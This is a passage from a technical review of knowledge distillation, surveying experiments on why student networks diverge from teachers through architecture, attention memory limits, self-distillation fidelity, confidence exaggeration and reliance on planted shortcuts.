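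| Network | Teacher | Ordinary digits | Scaled digits | Shifted digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | None | 0.992 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| Fully connected | None | 0.985 | 0.794 | 0.373 |
| Fully connected | Fully connected | 0.985 | 0.839 | 0.395 |
| Fully connected | Convolutional | 0.988 | 0.904 | 0.510 |
| Convolutional | Convolutional | 0.991 | 0.951 | 0.978 |
| Convolutional | Fully connected | 0.990 | 0.955 | 0.976 |

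On scaled digits, the convolutional teacher closed about 65 percent of the gap, leaving 6 points. A fully connected teacher closed 27 percent, so part of the convolutional teacher's gain would have come from any teacher. On shifted digits, the convolutional teacher closed only 23 percent of the gap, leaving 47 points.

The table compares a convolutional student with a fully connected student that learned from the same kind of teacher on the same distillation set, a comparison the tree experiments lacked. The convolutional student scored 0.991 on ordinary digits and 0.978 on shifted ones, while the fully connected student scored 0.988 and 0.510. The student's architecture is the obvious cause of the gap on shifted digits. Architecture can also help a student outperform its teacher, since convolutional students that learned from fully connected teachers scored 0.976 on shifted digits, where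 fully connected networks score below 0.4. The fully connected student's errors are a capability failure, because misreading a shifted digit serves no other goal.

### What outputs can carry

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li and colleagues) uses a linear classifier to explain how outputs can carry a teacher's biases. Suppose the teacher computes $z=w\cdot x+b$ from $m$ input features and chooses a class by the sign of $z$. A student trained on correct labels needs only to get the sign right, which many choices of weights do. If the student learns from $z$ instead, each example gives it an equation to satisfy. With $m+1$ independent examples, the only solution is the teacher's own $w$ and $b$, so the student matches the teacher on every input, including those unlike its training data.

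This only works if the examples vary in every direction, and MNIST digits do not. They sit in the middle of the image, and some pixels near the edge are blank in every training image. The fully connected student's weights on those pixels are always multiplied by zero, so they do not affect the loss and stay near their random starting values whatever the teacher outputs. Shifting a digit can put ink on those pixels, which is probably one reason the fully connected student gained so little on shifted digits. A convolutional student avoids the problem because it uses the same filter weights at the edge as in the middle.

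A large enough fully connected network could still reproduce the teacher exactly. For example, a 3-by-3 filter has nine weights and produces 676 outputs from a 28-by-28 image. A fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs has 529,984 weights. It computes the same function if 523,900 of them are zero and the other 6,084 repeat the filter's nine values in the right places. The distillation loss doesn't require this arrangement, and gradient descent has no particular tendency to find it.

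Ojha and colleagues also measured transfer between full-sized image networks. They trained a convolutional teacher on images with altered colours, and it gave an image and its recoloured version the same label 92.5 percent of the time. A smaller convolutional network did so 71.3 percent of the time when trained without a teacher, and 82.1 percent when distilled from the teacher on images without these colour changes, which closed about half the gap. The benefit was smaller when the teacher was a Transformer. Images designed to fool a convolutional teacher also fooled its convolutional student more often than they fooled an independent network, but a Transformer teacher had no such effect on a convolutional student. Ojha and colleagues suggest that current distillation methods cannot overcome such a large difference in architecture.

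### A memory of fixed size

Developers now distill Transformers into recurrent models to save memory. A Transformer's attention layer computes three vectors for each token: a key, a value and a query. It stores every key $k_i$ and value $v_i$, and uses the current query $q_t$ to retrieve a weighted average of the values. Linear attention, a recurrent alternative, adds each key-value pair to a single matrix $S_t$:

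$$\text{softmax attention: } o_t=\sum_{i\le t}\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j\le t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j}}\,v_i \qquad\quad \text{linear attention: } S_t=S_{t-1}+k_tv_t^{\top},\quad o_t=S_t^{\top}q_t=\sum_{i\le t}(q_t\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

The Transformer's store grows with the text, while $S_t$ stays the same size. State-space models such as Mamba use a similar update, with a factor that makes older content fade.

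Storing everything in one matrix causes interference. Suppose the first two keys are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. A query of $(1,0)$ returns $v_1$ exactly. A third key must overlap with at least one of the others. If it is $(0.6,0.8)$, the same query returns $v_1+0.6v_3$. Softmax attention keeps the three values separate and can put nearly all the weight on the best match.

The size of the matrix also sets an absolute limit on what it can hold. A matrix with 1,024 entries of 16 bits each holds 16,384 bits. Choosing one value out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so the matrix can hold at most 1,365 random values, however well the model is trained. Real models hold far fewer. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small models to recall random key-value pairs and found that they retrieved about one pair for every 32 entries in the state. At that rate, a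 model with 1,024 entries retrieves about 32 pairs, so it answers about half the queries correctly when its input contains 64 pairs. Adding parameters without enlarging the state made little difference. Softmax attention solved every setting in the same comparison.

Language models have much larger states. Lindqvist and Orvieto estimated that one layer of their 340-million-parameter models could retrieve about 3,600 pairs. When they trained a single layer of this size on 4,096 pairs, the best version retrieved 3,442.

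### Hard limits and preferences

A student may fail to copy its teacher because of a hard limit, where no setting of its weights reproduces the teacher's function, or because of a preference, where such a setting exists but training leads to a different one. Better training data can help with a preference but not with a hard limit. The fully connected network's trouble with shifted digits comes from a preference, while the inability of a 1,024-entry state to recall 2,000 random values is a hard limit.

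When a recurrent language model copies poorly, the cause can be a preference in what it learns rather than a limit on what it can store. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave their models a passage followed by an exact copy and measured how many tokens of the copy they predicted. With a 2,048-token passage, the softmax model predicted 95.4 percent, while DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, predicted 56 percent. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did little better than the 50 percent it achieved without seeing the passage first. After they trained DeltaNet on copying, it reached 99.8 percent at that length with a state of the same size, so its memory had already been large enough.

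Ordinary text provides little training signal for this ability. Only 1.7 percent of tokens in Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. Training on copying alone reduced accuracy on text without an earlier copy from 49.4 to 22.4 percent. They got better results with a milder change, repeating some sentences within the training text and giving more weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant context. This raised linear models' accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 points on average, with a small loss in general language modelling.

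Attention also has weaknesses on long inputs. After training on copies of up to 4,096 tokens, the softmax model fell to 3 percent accuracy at 8,192 tokens, while DeltaNet still had 62 percent at 16,384. A Transformer may therefore not be an aligned teacher on inputs much longer than its training text, and a recurrent student that diverges from it on those inputs could be the better model. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models had no teachers, but the same distinction between limits and preferences applies to students with this kind of memory.

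### What distilled recurrent models keep and lose

In *Attention to Mamba*, Moudgil, Huang and colleagues (2026) converted Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter Transformer, into a Mamba model with no attention layers. They first trained linear-attention layers to imitate the teacher's attention layers. They then used the result to initialize the Mamba model, which they trained further on ordinary text.

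The student's perplexity was 14.01, close to the teacher's 13.86, though this comparison favours the student because it had just trained on text from the same collection as the test. On nine common benchmarks, its scores ranged from 1.1 points above the teacher's to 5.4 below. The largest loss was on Lambada, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage, where the student scored 32.7 and the teacher 42.1. In about 80 percent of Lambada passages, that word has already appeared, and Moudgil and colleagues attribute the loss to linear attention's weak recall. The passages are only a few sentences long, so the state probably did not run out of room, and a preference seems a more likely explanation. They did not give a softmax student the same further training, which would have shown how much of the loss came from the architecture.

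The student's starting weights also mattered. When Moudgil and colleagues distilled the teacher directly into a Mamba model, without this preparation, perplexity stayed above 100. Copying the teacher's weights but skipping the imitation stage gave a perplexity of 15.74 and a Lambada score of 25.5.

Losses are larger on longer inputs. Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, tested several published students on mathematics and on finding facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. The last two rows of the table show students the researchers trained with their own method, OPAL. A hybrid student keeps some attention layers and replaces the rest.

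| Student | Teacher | Design | Share of teacher's retrieval score | Share of teacher's mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRWKV6-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Recurrent | 0.1% | 21.6% |
| Llamba-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Recurrent | 0.8% | 47.0% |
| HypeNet-5B | Qwen3-4B | Hybrid | 58.0% | 10.9% |
| Zebra-Llama-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Hybrid | 68.0% | 59.9% |
| OPAL-Qwen3 | Qwen3-4B | Hybrid | 100.0% | 83.4% |
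| OPAL-MiMo | MiMo-7B | Hybrid | 100.7% | 93.4% |

The fully recurrent students found almost nothing, even though their teachers scored above 94 percent. The earlier hybrids did better, but their accuracy fell as the text grew longer. When the text contained several similar facts, Zebra-Llama-8B found the right one 73 percent of the time at 4,000 tokens and 27 percent at 32,000. These students differ in teacher, size and training data as well as design, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of attention layers.

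### Hybrid students and on-policy training

OPAL keeps every fourth attention layer of a 36-layer Transformer and replaces the other 27 with a form of linear attention. Training then has three stages:

1. Each new layer learns to reproduce the internal signals of the layer it replaces.
2. The whole student learns to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on fixed text.
3. The student trains by on-policy distillation, on answers that start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000.

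The last stage addresses compounding errors, as DAgger does in controllers. In a recurrent student, a mistake also alters the state that summarizes the earlier text, and every later prediction depends on that state. Before this stage, students sometimes began repeating themselves or producing unrelated prose.

Raje and colleagues tested the importance of on-policy training by continuing one student's training in three ways after the second stage. After 400 million more tokens, the version trained on its own answers solved 33.3 percent of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The version trained on fixed text solved 17.1 percent, and the version trained on the teacher's answers solved 17.5 percent. All three had the same architecture and started this stage with the same weights, so the source of the training text made the difference. Earlier students were therefore probably capable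 of much of what they had lost.

The perfect retrieval score should be treated with some caution, because the third stage included artificial retrieval exercises of 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, similar in kind and length to the test. The students still differ from their teachers in mathematics. OPAL-MiMo beat its teacher by 4.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but fell 5.9 points behind on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of such problems from templates. OPAL-Qwen3 was 9.1 points behind its teacher on GSM8K and 17.3 behind on GSM-Symbolic. The lower scores are losses of capability, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the new layers from that of the training data.

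The choice of which attention to keep also matters. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) selects whole attention layers to keep, optimizing the choice jointly, and the resulting students retain strong long-context retrieval. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) selects individual attention heads, the separate units within a layer. It identifies the few heads that perform retrieval in the teacher and keeps only those. The resulting students use far fewer attention heads than earlier hybrids and reach comparable accuracy. A few of their recurrent heads also affect retrieval.

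Later training can undo the recovery. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that several distilled hybrids with strong recall lost much of it after fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning. The likely cause is that each step depends mostly on nearby text, so the training weakens attention to distant tokens.

### Matching more than outputs

If a teacher's outputs carry only part of its bias, a developer can also train the student to match the teacher's internal workings. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *Attention Bridge*, using Transformer teachers and Mamba students to classify images. Mamba has internal signals that play roughly the same roles as a Transformer's keys and queries, and a small temporary network translates them so the student can learn to match the teacher's. With 1 percent of the ImageNet training images, a small student reached 27.8 percent accuracy,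 compared with 20.4 percent when it matched outputs alone and 11.2 percent without a teacher. Inserting the teacher's attention directly into Mamba made performance collapse. With the full dataset, matching for too long restricted the student. These tests used ordinary ImageNet images, so they don't show whether the student also generalized more like a Transformer to other kinds of image.

Jacobian matching adds information about how the teacher's outputs change near each training input. The Jacobian $J(x)$ lists the rate at which each output changes with each input feature, and the method adds a penalty to the usual loss:

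$$\lVert J_{\text{student}}(x)-J_{\text{teacher}}(x)\rVert^2$$

Jacobian matching constrains the student near the distillation set but not far from it. In the introduction's toy example, the teacher returns $x$ and a student returns $x+x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$, which matches the teacher at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At $x=0$ the teacher's slope is 1 and the student's is $-5$, so the penalty is 36 and rules this student out. But a student that returns $x+[x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)]^2$ matches the teacher's values and slopes at all four points, and at $x=4$ it returns 580 while the teacher returns 4.

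Wu, Lubana and colleagues compared this method with contrastive distillation in *What Mechanisms Does Knowledge Distillation Distill?* Contrastive distillation trains the student's internal representation of an image to be similar enough to the teacher's that a third network, trained jointly, can tell which pairs come from the same image. They built images with three cues to the correct class: a photograph, a picture of clothing beside it, and the position of a box of random pixels. They varied which cues appeared in the teacher's training data, the distillation set and the test data, which gave 343 combinations for each method.

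With ordinary distillation, students tended to learn the box and ignore the photograph when both datasets contained the box. Jacobian matching had small effects, making students somewhat less likely to pick up cues that appeared only in the distillation set. Contrastive distillation brought students' outputs closest to the teacher's and reduced their reliance on the box, but students learned slowly, and their accuracy was about 40 percent lower within the fixed training time. Wu and colleagues think longer training might prevent this drop in accuracy.

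In a separate task with strings of bits, Jacobian matching helped students learn a difficult rule from a teacher that used that rule. Jacobian matching could not help when an easy shortcut gave the right answer in every distillation example, a problem that also affects students of robust teachers. The image experiments used the same architecture for teachers and students, so they don't show whether either method can transfer a bias between architectures.

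BIRD, short for Behavior Induction via Representation-structure Distillation, matches the geometry of the teacher's internal representations. If the teacher represents two images as similar and a third as different, the student should do the same, but it can use different internal units to do so. Pogoncheff and Beyeler (2025), in *BIRD*, measure the match with linear CKA (centred kernel alignment):

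$$\mathrm{CKA}(U,V)=\frac{\lVert V^{\top}U\rVert_F^2}{\lVert U^{\top}U\rVert_F\,\lVert V^{\top}V\rVert_F},\qquad \text{loss}=\alpha\,L_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)\,(1-\mathrm{CKA})$$

$U$ and $V$ hold the teacher's and student's internal signals, with one row per image and each column centred on zero. $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 when the two geometries are the same apart from rotation and overall scale. $L_{\text{task}}$ is the student's ordinary loss on its own task, so the teacher and student need not share classes or training data.

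In the main experiments, teachers learned to classify images despite 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise. Students saw only clean images from a harder dataset, and Pogoncheff and Beyeler tested them on clean images and on four other kinds of corruption. They measured how much each method closed the gap between its student and one trained directly on corrupted images. When teachers had learned ten classes and students learned 100, BIRD closed 32.6 percent of the gap on average, and the next best method closed 16.2 percent. When students of the ten-class teachers learned TinyImageNet's larger set of classes, BIRD closed only 16.2 percent. BIRD also closed 22.4 percent with a student 25 times the size of its teacher.

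Pogoncheff and Beyeler paired 144 teachers with students on three datasets. Three measurements of the teacher's representations explained 74 to 85 percent of the variation in how robust the students became. The most informative measurement was how well the teacher's features kept their predictive value on corrupted images. All the networks were convolutional, so the study doesn't test the larger change from an attention-based teacher to a convolutional or recurrent student.

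Results with language models were mixed. When a small GPT-2 model taught larger ones, BIRD raised the share of the gap closed on science questions from 17.7 to 24.2 percent for the largest student. It lowered the share for one student on commonsense questions. On a set of yes-or-no questions, neither BIRD nor ordinary soft labels helped students outperform their teacher. In a 2026 version of the paper, Pogoncheff and Beyeler report that BIRD also improves the safety of language models when combined with Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

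## Students with the same architecture as the teacher

In the shifted-digit experiment, the student's architecture was the obvious cause of the divergence. Self-distillation, where the student and teacher have the same architecture, shows how much they disagree without that cause. The student could in principle copy its teacher perfectly, because the teacher's own weights would minimize the distillation loss. In practice it often doesn't, so differences in architecture can't be the whole explanation for divergence.

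### Agreement and accuracy

Stanton and colleagues tried self-distillation on several tasks, always with test data of the same kind as the training data. For an easy task, they trained a small convolutional network on only 200 handwritten digits, and it reached about 85 percent accuracy. They then distilled it into a network with the same architecture, using several hundred thousand images. The student gave the same answer as its teacher on over 99 percent of test images.

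Larger networks copied their teachers less closely. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 student agreed with its ResNet-50 teacher on 85.5 percent of test images, although it was slightly more accurate (75.3 percent against 74.8). A recurrent network that classified film reviews agreed with its teacher on 86.5 percent and was about one percentage point more accurate. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, agreement between a ResNet-56 student and its ResNet-56 teacher stayed below 80 percent. These students diverged from their teachers without losing capability, and there is no sign that they had a different goal.

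As Stanton and colleagues added artificial images to the CIFAR-100 distillation set, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate, until it was no longer more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher was an average of three networks, which made it more accurate than a single student, agreement and accuracy rose together.

High fidelity can also hide a failure. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, analyse a simple model in which the right answer depends partly on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that strengthening this factor raises the student's error on the true task but does not change its error against the teacher, so a developer who measured only fidelity would miss the problem. The failure comes from the teacher, so the student has copied it rather than diverged.

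### Students that miss on their own training inputs

Low agreement between student and teacher could mean that the distillation set is too small to show how the teacher behaves on other inputs. Stanton and colleagues tested this by distilling a five-network teacher on rotated, recoloured, blended and artificial images. Blending pairs of images worked best, with test agreement of 86 percent, against 84.5 percent for ordinary flips and crops. Students of an unrelated teacher often agreed with this teacher nearly as much. New real images didn't help much either. When they trained teachers on half of CIFAR-100 and distilled them on the other half, or on both halves, agreement peaked at about 85 percent.

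The students failed to match their teachers even on the distillation set. A ResNet-56 student agreed with its ResNet-56 teacher on 95 percent of the images it had trained on when these included 50,000 added artificial images, but on only 60 percent when training used a combination of rotations, vertical flips and colour changes. More varied inputs give the student more information about the teacher, but they also make the loss harder to minimize.

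Longer training was not a practical way to make the student match its teacher. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its teacher on 79.0 percent of its training images after 300 passes through the data and 83.3 percent after 5,000. Switching the optimizer from stochastic gradient descent to Adam lowered agreement.

Stanton and colleagues then started the student at a point between random weights and the teacher's trained weights:

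$$\theta_{\text{start}}=m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}}+(1-m)\,\theta_{\text{random}}$$

With $m$ at 0.25 or below, training ended in a poor solution. At 0.375, the student reached nearly 100 percent agreement. A perfect copy was therefore available to this architecture, and gradient descent did not find it from an ordinary starting point. Starting the student from the weights that the teacher had *before* training made no difference. Test agreement was 77.1 percent, against 77.2 percent from unrelated random weights. (Shared starting weights matter much more in some language-model experiments, which a later section covers.)

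These students did not fit their training data, so their problem is somewhat different from inductive bias as the introduction defined it. A student that disagrees with its teacher outside the training distribution may also have failed to fit its training data, which is a reason to check first whether the two agree on the distillation set.

### Exaggerated confidence

*On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues, 2023) compared teacher and student on each input, using the probability $p$ that each model gave to the teacher's top answer, converted to log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. On images where the teacher had low confidence, the student tended to have even less.

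To measure the effect, they fitted a line relating the student's confidence to the teacher's on the quarter of images where the teacher was least confident. A slope above 1 means that the student exaggerates differences in the teacher's confidence. For ResNet-56 self-distillation on CIFAR-100, the slope was 1.26 on training images and 1.22 on test images. On test images, it was above 1 in every image experiment, including those where the student had a different architecture. On training images, it was not always above 1, and the exceptions were mainly with CIFAR-10 and with MobileNet, a compact network.

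The evidence from text is weaker. When the pattern appeared, students showed extra confidence on inputs where the teacher was already confident. Only three of six same-architecture students had a test slope above 1 on those inputs, and one had a slope of 0.38.

### The linear argument

Nagarajan and colleagues trace the exaggeration to gradient descent, using a linear model they can solve exactly. The examples in a dataset vary a lot along some combinations of features, called the leading directions, and little along others. An eigenvalue $\lambda$ measures the variation along each direction. As with spectral bias, gradient descent learns the directions with large eigenvalues first.

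Suppose the teacher starts from zero and trains on the real labels for a time $T$. Along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, it learns a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda T}$ of the full solution. The student then trains for a time $t$ on the teacher's outputs, in which that direction has already shrunk. It learns a fraction of what is left:

$$\text{teacher: } 1-e^{-\lambda T}\qquad\qquad \text{student: } (1-e^{-\lambda t})(1-e^{-\lambda T})$$

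For example, suppose the teacher and student each train long enough to learn 90 percent of their target along the leading direction, and a weaker direction has a tenth of the eigenvalue. Each model then learns about 21 percent of its target along the weaker direction. The student ends up with 81 percent of the teacher's target along the leading direction and 4 percent along the weaker one.

Some of that loss comes from incomplete training, so the fair comparison is with a teacher whose training stopped when it had also learned 81 percent of the leading direction. That teacher would have learned 15 percent of the weaker direction, over three times as much as the student.

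The theorem says that this holds in general. Let $\lambda_1>\lambda_2$ be the two eigenvalues, and write $a=e^{-\lambda_1 t}$, $b=e^{-\lambda_1 T}$ and $\kappa=\lambda_2/\lambda_1$, which is below 1. When teacher and student have learned equally much of the leading direction, the teacher's lead along the weaker one is

$$a^{\kappa}+b^{\kappa}-(ab)^{\kappa}-(a+b-ab)^{\kappa}$$

The numbers $a$ and $b$ have the same sum as $ab$ and $a+b-ab$, but they lie closer together. When two numbers have a fixed sum, raising each to a power below 1 and adding the results gives a larger total the closer together they are, so the lead is always positive.

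The proof covers linear regression with squared loss, infinitesimal training steps and more parameters than examples. Nagarajan and colleagues also checked the prediction with ordinary training steps and cross-entropy loss in three small models: a linear model on fixed random features, a two-layer network on MNIST and a three-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. In nearly all the pairs of directions they sampled, the student's first-layer weights favoured the leading direction more than the teacher's did. Their evidence for deeper layers is only preliminary.

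Real networks clearly differ from the theory in one way. As $t$ grows, the linear student's extra factor approaches 1, so the student eventually copies the teacher exactly. But students trained on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet were still underconfident after about twice the usual training. They may have needed even more training, or they may have been stuck, as Stanton and colleagues' students seem to have been.

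### Why disagreeing can help

Wrong labels tend to lie along the weaker directions, because a random mistake on one image doesn't fit the broad pattern of the others. If the weaker direction in the example contains only such mistakes, the student has learned 4 percent of them and the early-stopped teacher 15 percent, though both have learned the broad pattern equally well.

Nagarajan and colleagues tested this by changing 20 percent of CIFAR-100's training labels at random. The teacher had low confidence in the wrong labels, and the student had even less. The teacher's test accuracy was 69.8 percent, and the student's was 72.7 percent. With the original labels, the student's gain was smaller, at 74.6 percent compared with the teacher's 72.5 percent.

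The same bias hurts the student when the weaker directions contain real signal. Self-distillation did not help on ImageNet, where a ResNet-18 teacher classified only 78 percent of its own training images correctly. In a more controlled test on CIFAR-100, distillation helped when the teacher had fitted every training label and hurt when it had fitted only half the dataset. Nagarajan and colleagues suggest that an underfitted teacher has not finished learning some important directions, and that distillation weakens them further.

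An aligned teacher's handling of a rare exception could be one of those true details. If the exception accounts for little of the variation in the distillation set, even a student with the teacher's architecture will tend to learn it late. None of these experiments tested this outside the training distribution.

### What a fair test of architecture holds fixed

Li and He, whose bound appeared in the introduction, split the divergence $K$ between the teacher's and student's training processes into two parts:

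$$K=\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(\hat D\,\|\,D)}_{\text{dataset term}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat D}\big[\mathrm{KL}(f_S\mid\hat D\;\|\;f_T\mid D)\big]}_{\text{algorithm term}}$$

Here $D$ is the real dataset, $\hat D$ contains the same inputs with the teacher's labels, and $f_T$ and $f_S$ are the trained teacher and student. The dataset term measures how much the teacher's labels differ from the real ones. The algorithm term compares the models that the two training procedures would produce from the same data.

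Comparing students trained on the same distillation set from the same teacher, as described in the introduction, keeps the dataset term constant. But architecture is only one part of the algorithm term. The loss, optimizer, training time and starting weights are also part of it, so they should stay fixed too. In a linear example, Li and He bound the algorithm term by a sum in which one term comes from the student's limited capacity and the others would remain even if its capacity were unlimited.

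However, the split compares the range of models each procedure could produce, so it doesn't measure one student's fidelity to one teacher. If the teacher's labels were all correct and the student trained exactly as the teacher had, both terms would be zero, yet two runs from different random weights could still disagree on many inputs. A fair test needs several runs of each architecture, with a same-architecture student as the baseline. A ReLU network's training can never produce a function with true jumps, so $K$ is infinite when a tree copies the network, and the split is then more useful as a checklist than as a number.

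Abnar and colleagues' experiment with shifted digits, from the previous section, comes fairly close to this standard. The convolutional student scored only 0.3 points below its convolutional teacher, which is far too little to account for the fully connected student's 47-point loss. They compared accuracy, though, not agreement on each image.

*On the Memorization of Consistency Distillation for Diffusion Models* (2026) varies architecture and starting weights separately. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps, and the students learn to do it in two. With the teacher fixed, only the student with the same depth as the teacher kept producing better images throughout training. Students of other depths were much more stable when they started with the teacher weights that fit them, so starting weights offset part of the effect of a different architecture.

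### Larger replications

For *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025) trained over 4,000 models on images, sound and text. Their same-architecture students also shared the teacher's starting weights. As a control, they trained models of each kind on the correct labels alone, with the data in a different order. Each row of the table covers one teacher and gives the share of test inputs on which each model's top answer differed from that teacher's.

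| Student and teacher | Task | Control, no teacher | Distilled student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 from ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet | 15.3% | 15.1% |
| The same, teacher trained on altered images | TinyImageNet | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| VGGish from VGGish | Spoken commands | 14.4% | 11.4% |
| Nano-GPT from Nano-GPT | Next character in Shakespeare | 24.6% | 18.2% |
| ResNet-18 from ResNet-50 | TinyImageNet | 49.8% | 49.7% |
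| Pico-GPT from Nano-GPT | Next character in Shakespeare | 25.2% | 21.4% |

Distillation hardly changed the results in the first row. The teacher in that row had fitted its training images almost perfectly, so its labels were nearly identical to the correct ones and the student had little extra to copy. A teacher trained on altered images fitted them less closely, and its student copied more.

Changing the architecture made a large difference for images and a small one for text. ResNet-18 students disagreed with a ResNet-50 teacher about three times as often as ResNet-50 students did. Halving the width of the text model raised disagreement from 18.2 to 21.4 percent. A smaller student cannot share all its teacher's starting weights, so these comparisons don't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of starting weights.

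Where students did copy the teacher, they copied its mistakes more than its correct answers. Nano-GPT students agreed with the teacher about 10 points more where it was wrong and about 2 points more where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues consider this a safety concern. Part of the difference may arise because a model trained without a teacher already agrees with most of the right answers, so it has less room to gain there.

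They also found that replacing the teacher's labels with uniform ones, which contain no information, often gave the most accurate image and sound models. They conclude that distillation works largely as regularization, a general restraint on overfitting. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues show that this isn't true when the student has much less data than its teacher. With a tenth of CIFAR-100, distillation raised accuracy by 25.5 points over training on correct labels, while uniformly softened labels raised it by 0.4. With the full dataset, the gains were 2.1 and 0.5 points. Fidelity never reached 100 percent, but it rose with the accuracy gain, which partly revises Stanton and colleagues' finding.

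The link is weaker in language models. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports only weak correlations between students' performance and how closely their reasoning resembled the teacher's.

### Language models that teach themselves

In a newer form of self-distillation, one language model is both teacher and student. The teacher receives extra information, such as a worked solution, and the student learns to give the same answers without it. The two have the same architecture and starting weights.

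In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) used the same architecture for student and teacher and varied only the distillation set. They had a 7-billion-parameter model write 800 correct answers to mathematics problems without help and 800 with the full solution in its prompt, then trained a copy of the model on each set.

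| Training answers | AIME 2024 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Written without help | 51.0 | 90.9 |
| Written with the solution | 20.2 | 65.5 |

Every training answer was correct, but the two sets differed in style. In a sample of 100 problems, words such as "wait" and "maybe" appeared an average of 183 times in each unaided answer and 9 times in each answer written with the solution. The answers written with the solution were also about a sixth as long. Kim and colleagues argue that the student learned to write as if it already knew the solution, and so stopped doubting and checking its work. This is a severe capability failure on new problems that a difference in architecture or starting weights cannot have caused.

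On-policy training did not prevent the problem. When the teacher had the full solution, the student's AIME score fell by about 40 percent. The drop was smaller when the teacher had only the final write-up, without the reasoning that led to it.

In *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), Jukić and Titov reduced the damage by giving less weight to words that had low probability under the student model and penalizing rapid drift from a recent copy of the student. Across three model families, their students scored 5.7 to 8.6 points above the original models on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems. In *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026), 8-billion-parameter students trained in the same domain as the test matched their teacher on unfamiliar mathematics problems and beat it on unfamiliar graph-colouring problems. Students trained only on school mathematics did slightly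 worse than the teacher at graph colouring.

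## Debiased and robust teachers whose students rely on shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not in general. Developers can train a large model to ignore a known shortcut, but they often distill it on data where the shortcut still works. Every label in the distillation set is then consistent with both the intended rule and the shortcut, just as every action of the coin-seeking teacher in the introduction was also consistent with moving right.

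### Teachers that ignore a planted cue

In *Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation*, Chormai, Müller and Montavon (2026) distilled image classifiers that recognize 1,000 kinds of object into smaller networks that only had to distinguish five wading birds. They pasted a handwritten digit into one corner of the distillation images, always 0 for a spoonbill, 1 for a flamingo and so on. In the test images, they chose the digits at random. Nothing in the teachers' training had linked digits with birds, and the teachers remained at least 97 percent accurate.

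The table gives accuracy on the test images. The share of images with a digit was the same in training and testing, and guessing would score 20 percent.

| Teacher and student | Teacher, digits in all images | Student copying outputs: no digits | Half | All | SubDistill student, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, smaller ResNet-18 | 97.2 | 90.8 | 83.9 | 45.6 | 86.4 |
| WideResNet-101, MobileNetV4 | 98.4 | 90.0 | 62.7 | 32.0 | 66.9 |
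| ViT-B/16, EfficientFormerV2 | 99.6 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 24.0 | 58.3 |

A student that read only the digit would also score 20 percent, because a random digit matches the bird a fifth of the time. When Chormai and colleagues replaced parts of the image one at a time, the digit mattered most to the ResNet student that copied outputs. That student had probably learned to classify digits competently, which is closer to goal misgeneralization than to incompetence. All three students scored at least 90 percent without digits, so they were able to learn to recognize the birds and failed because of a bias toward the digit.

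SubDistill also matches the part of the teacher's internal signals that matters most for the five birds. With the same teacher, student architecture and images, it raised the ResNet student's accuracy from 45.6 to 86.4 percent. But Chormai and colleagues chose the settings for every method using validation images with random digits. A developer who didn't know about the shortcut would not have such images.

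### What a teacher's probabilities add

Chormai and colleagues did not train a student on the same images without a teacher, so their results don't show whether copying outputs made the problem better or worse. Bassi, Cavalli and Decherchi (2024) made that comparison on three tasks in *Explanation is All You Need in Distillation*. In the training images, each digit had its own colour, each of two dog breeds wore its own kind of tie, and each kind of object had its own background. The table gives accuracy after they swapped these cues to mislead the student.

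| Task | No teacher | Copying outputs | Copying explanations | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 0.18 | 87.3 | 98.3 | 98.7 |
| Dogs with ties | 62.4 | 75.2 | 77.2 | 96.0 |
| Objects on backgrounds | 9.8 | 52.4 | 69.2 | 71.4 |

The network trained without a teacher got almost every recoloured digit wrong, doing worse than the roughly 10 percent accuracy expected from guessing, because it had learned to identify digits by their colour. Training on the teacher's outputs mostly prevented this, even though colour predicted the correct digit in every training image.

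A likely reason is that colour does not predict the teacher's exact probabilities. Suppose all 3s are red. The teacher gives half of them a 10 percent chance of being an 8 and is certain about the rest. A student that sees only colour must give every red digit the same output, and its best choice is the average, 95 percent for "3" and 5 percent for "8". Its remaining loss is

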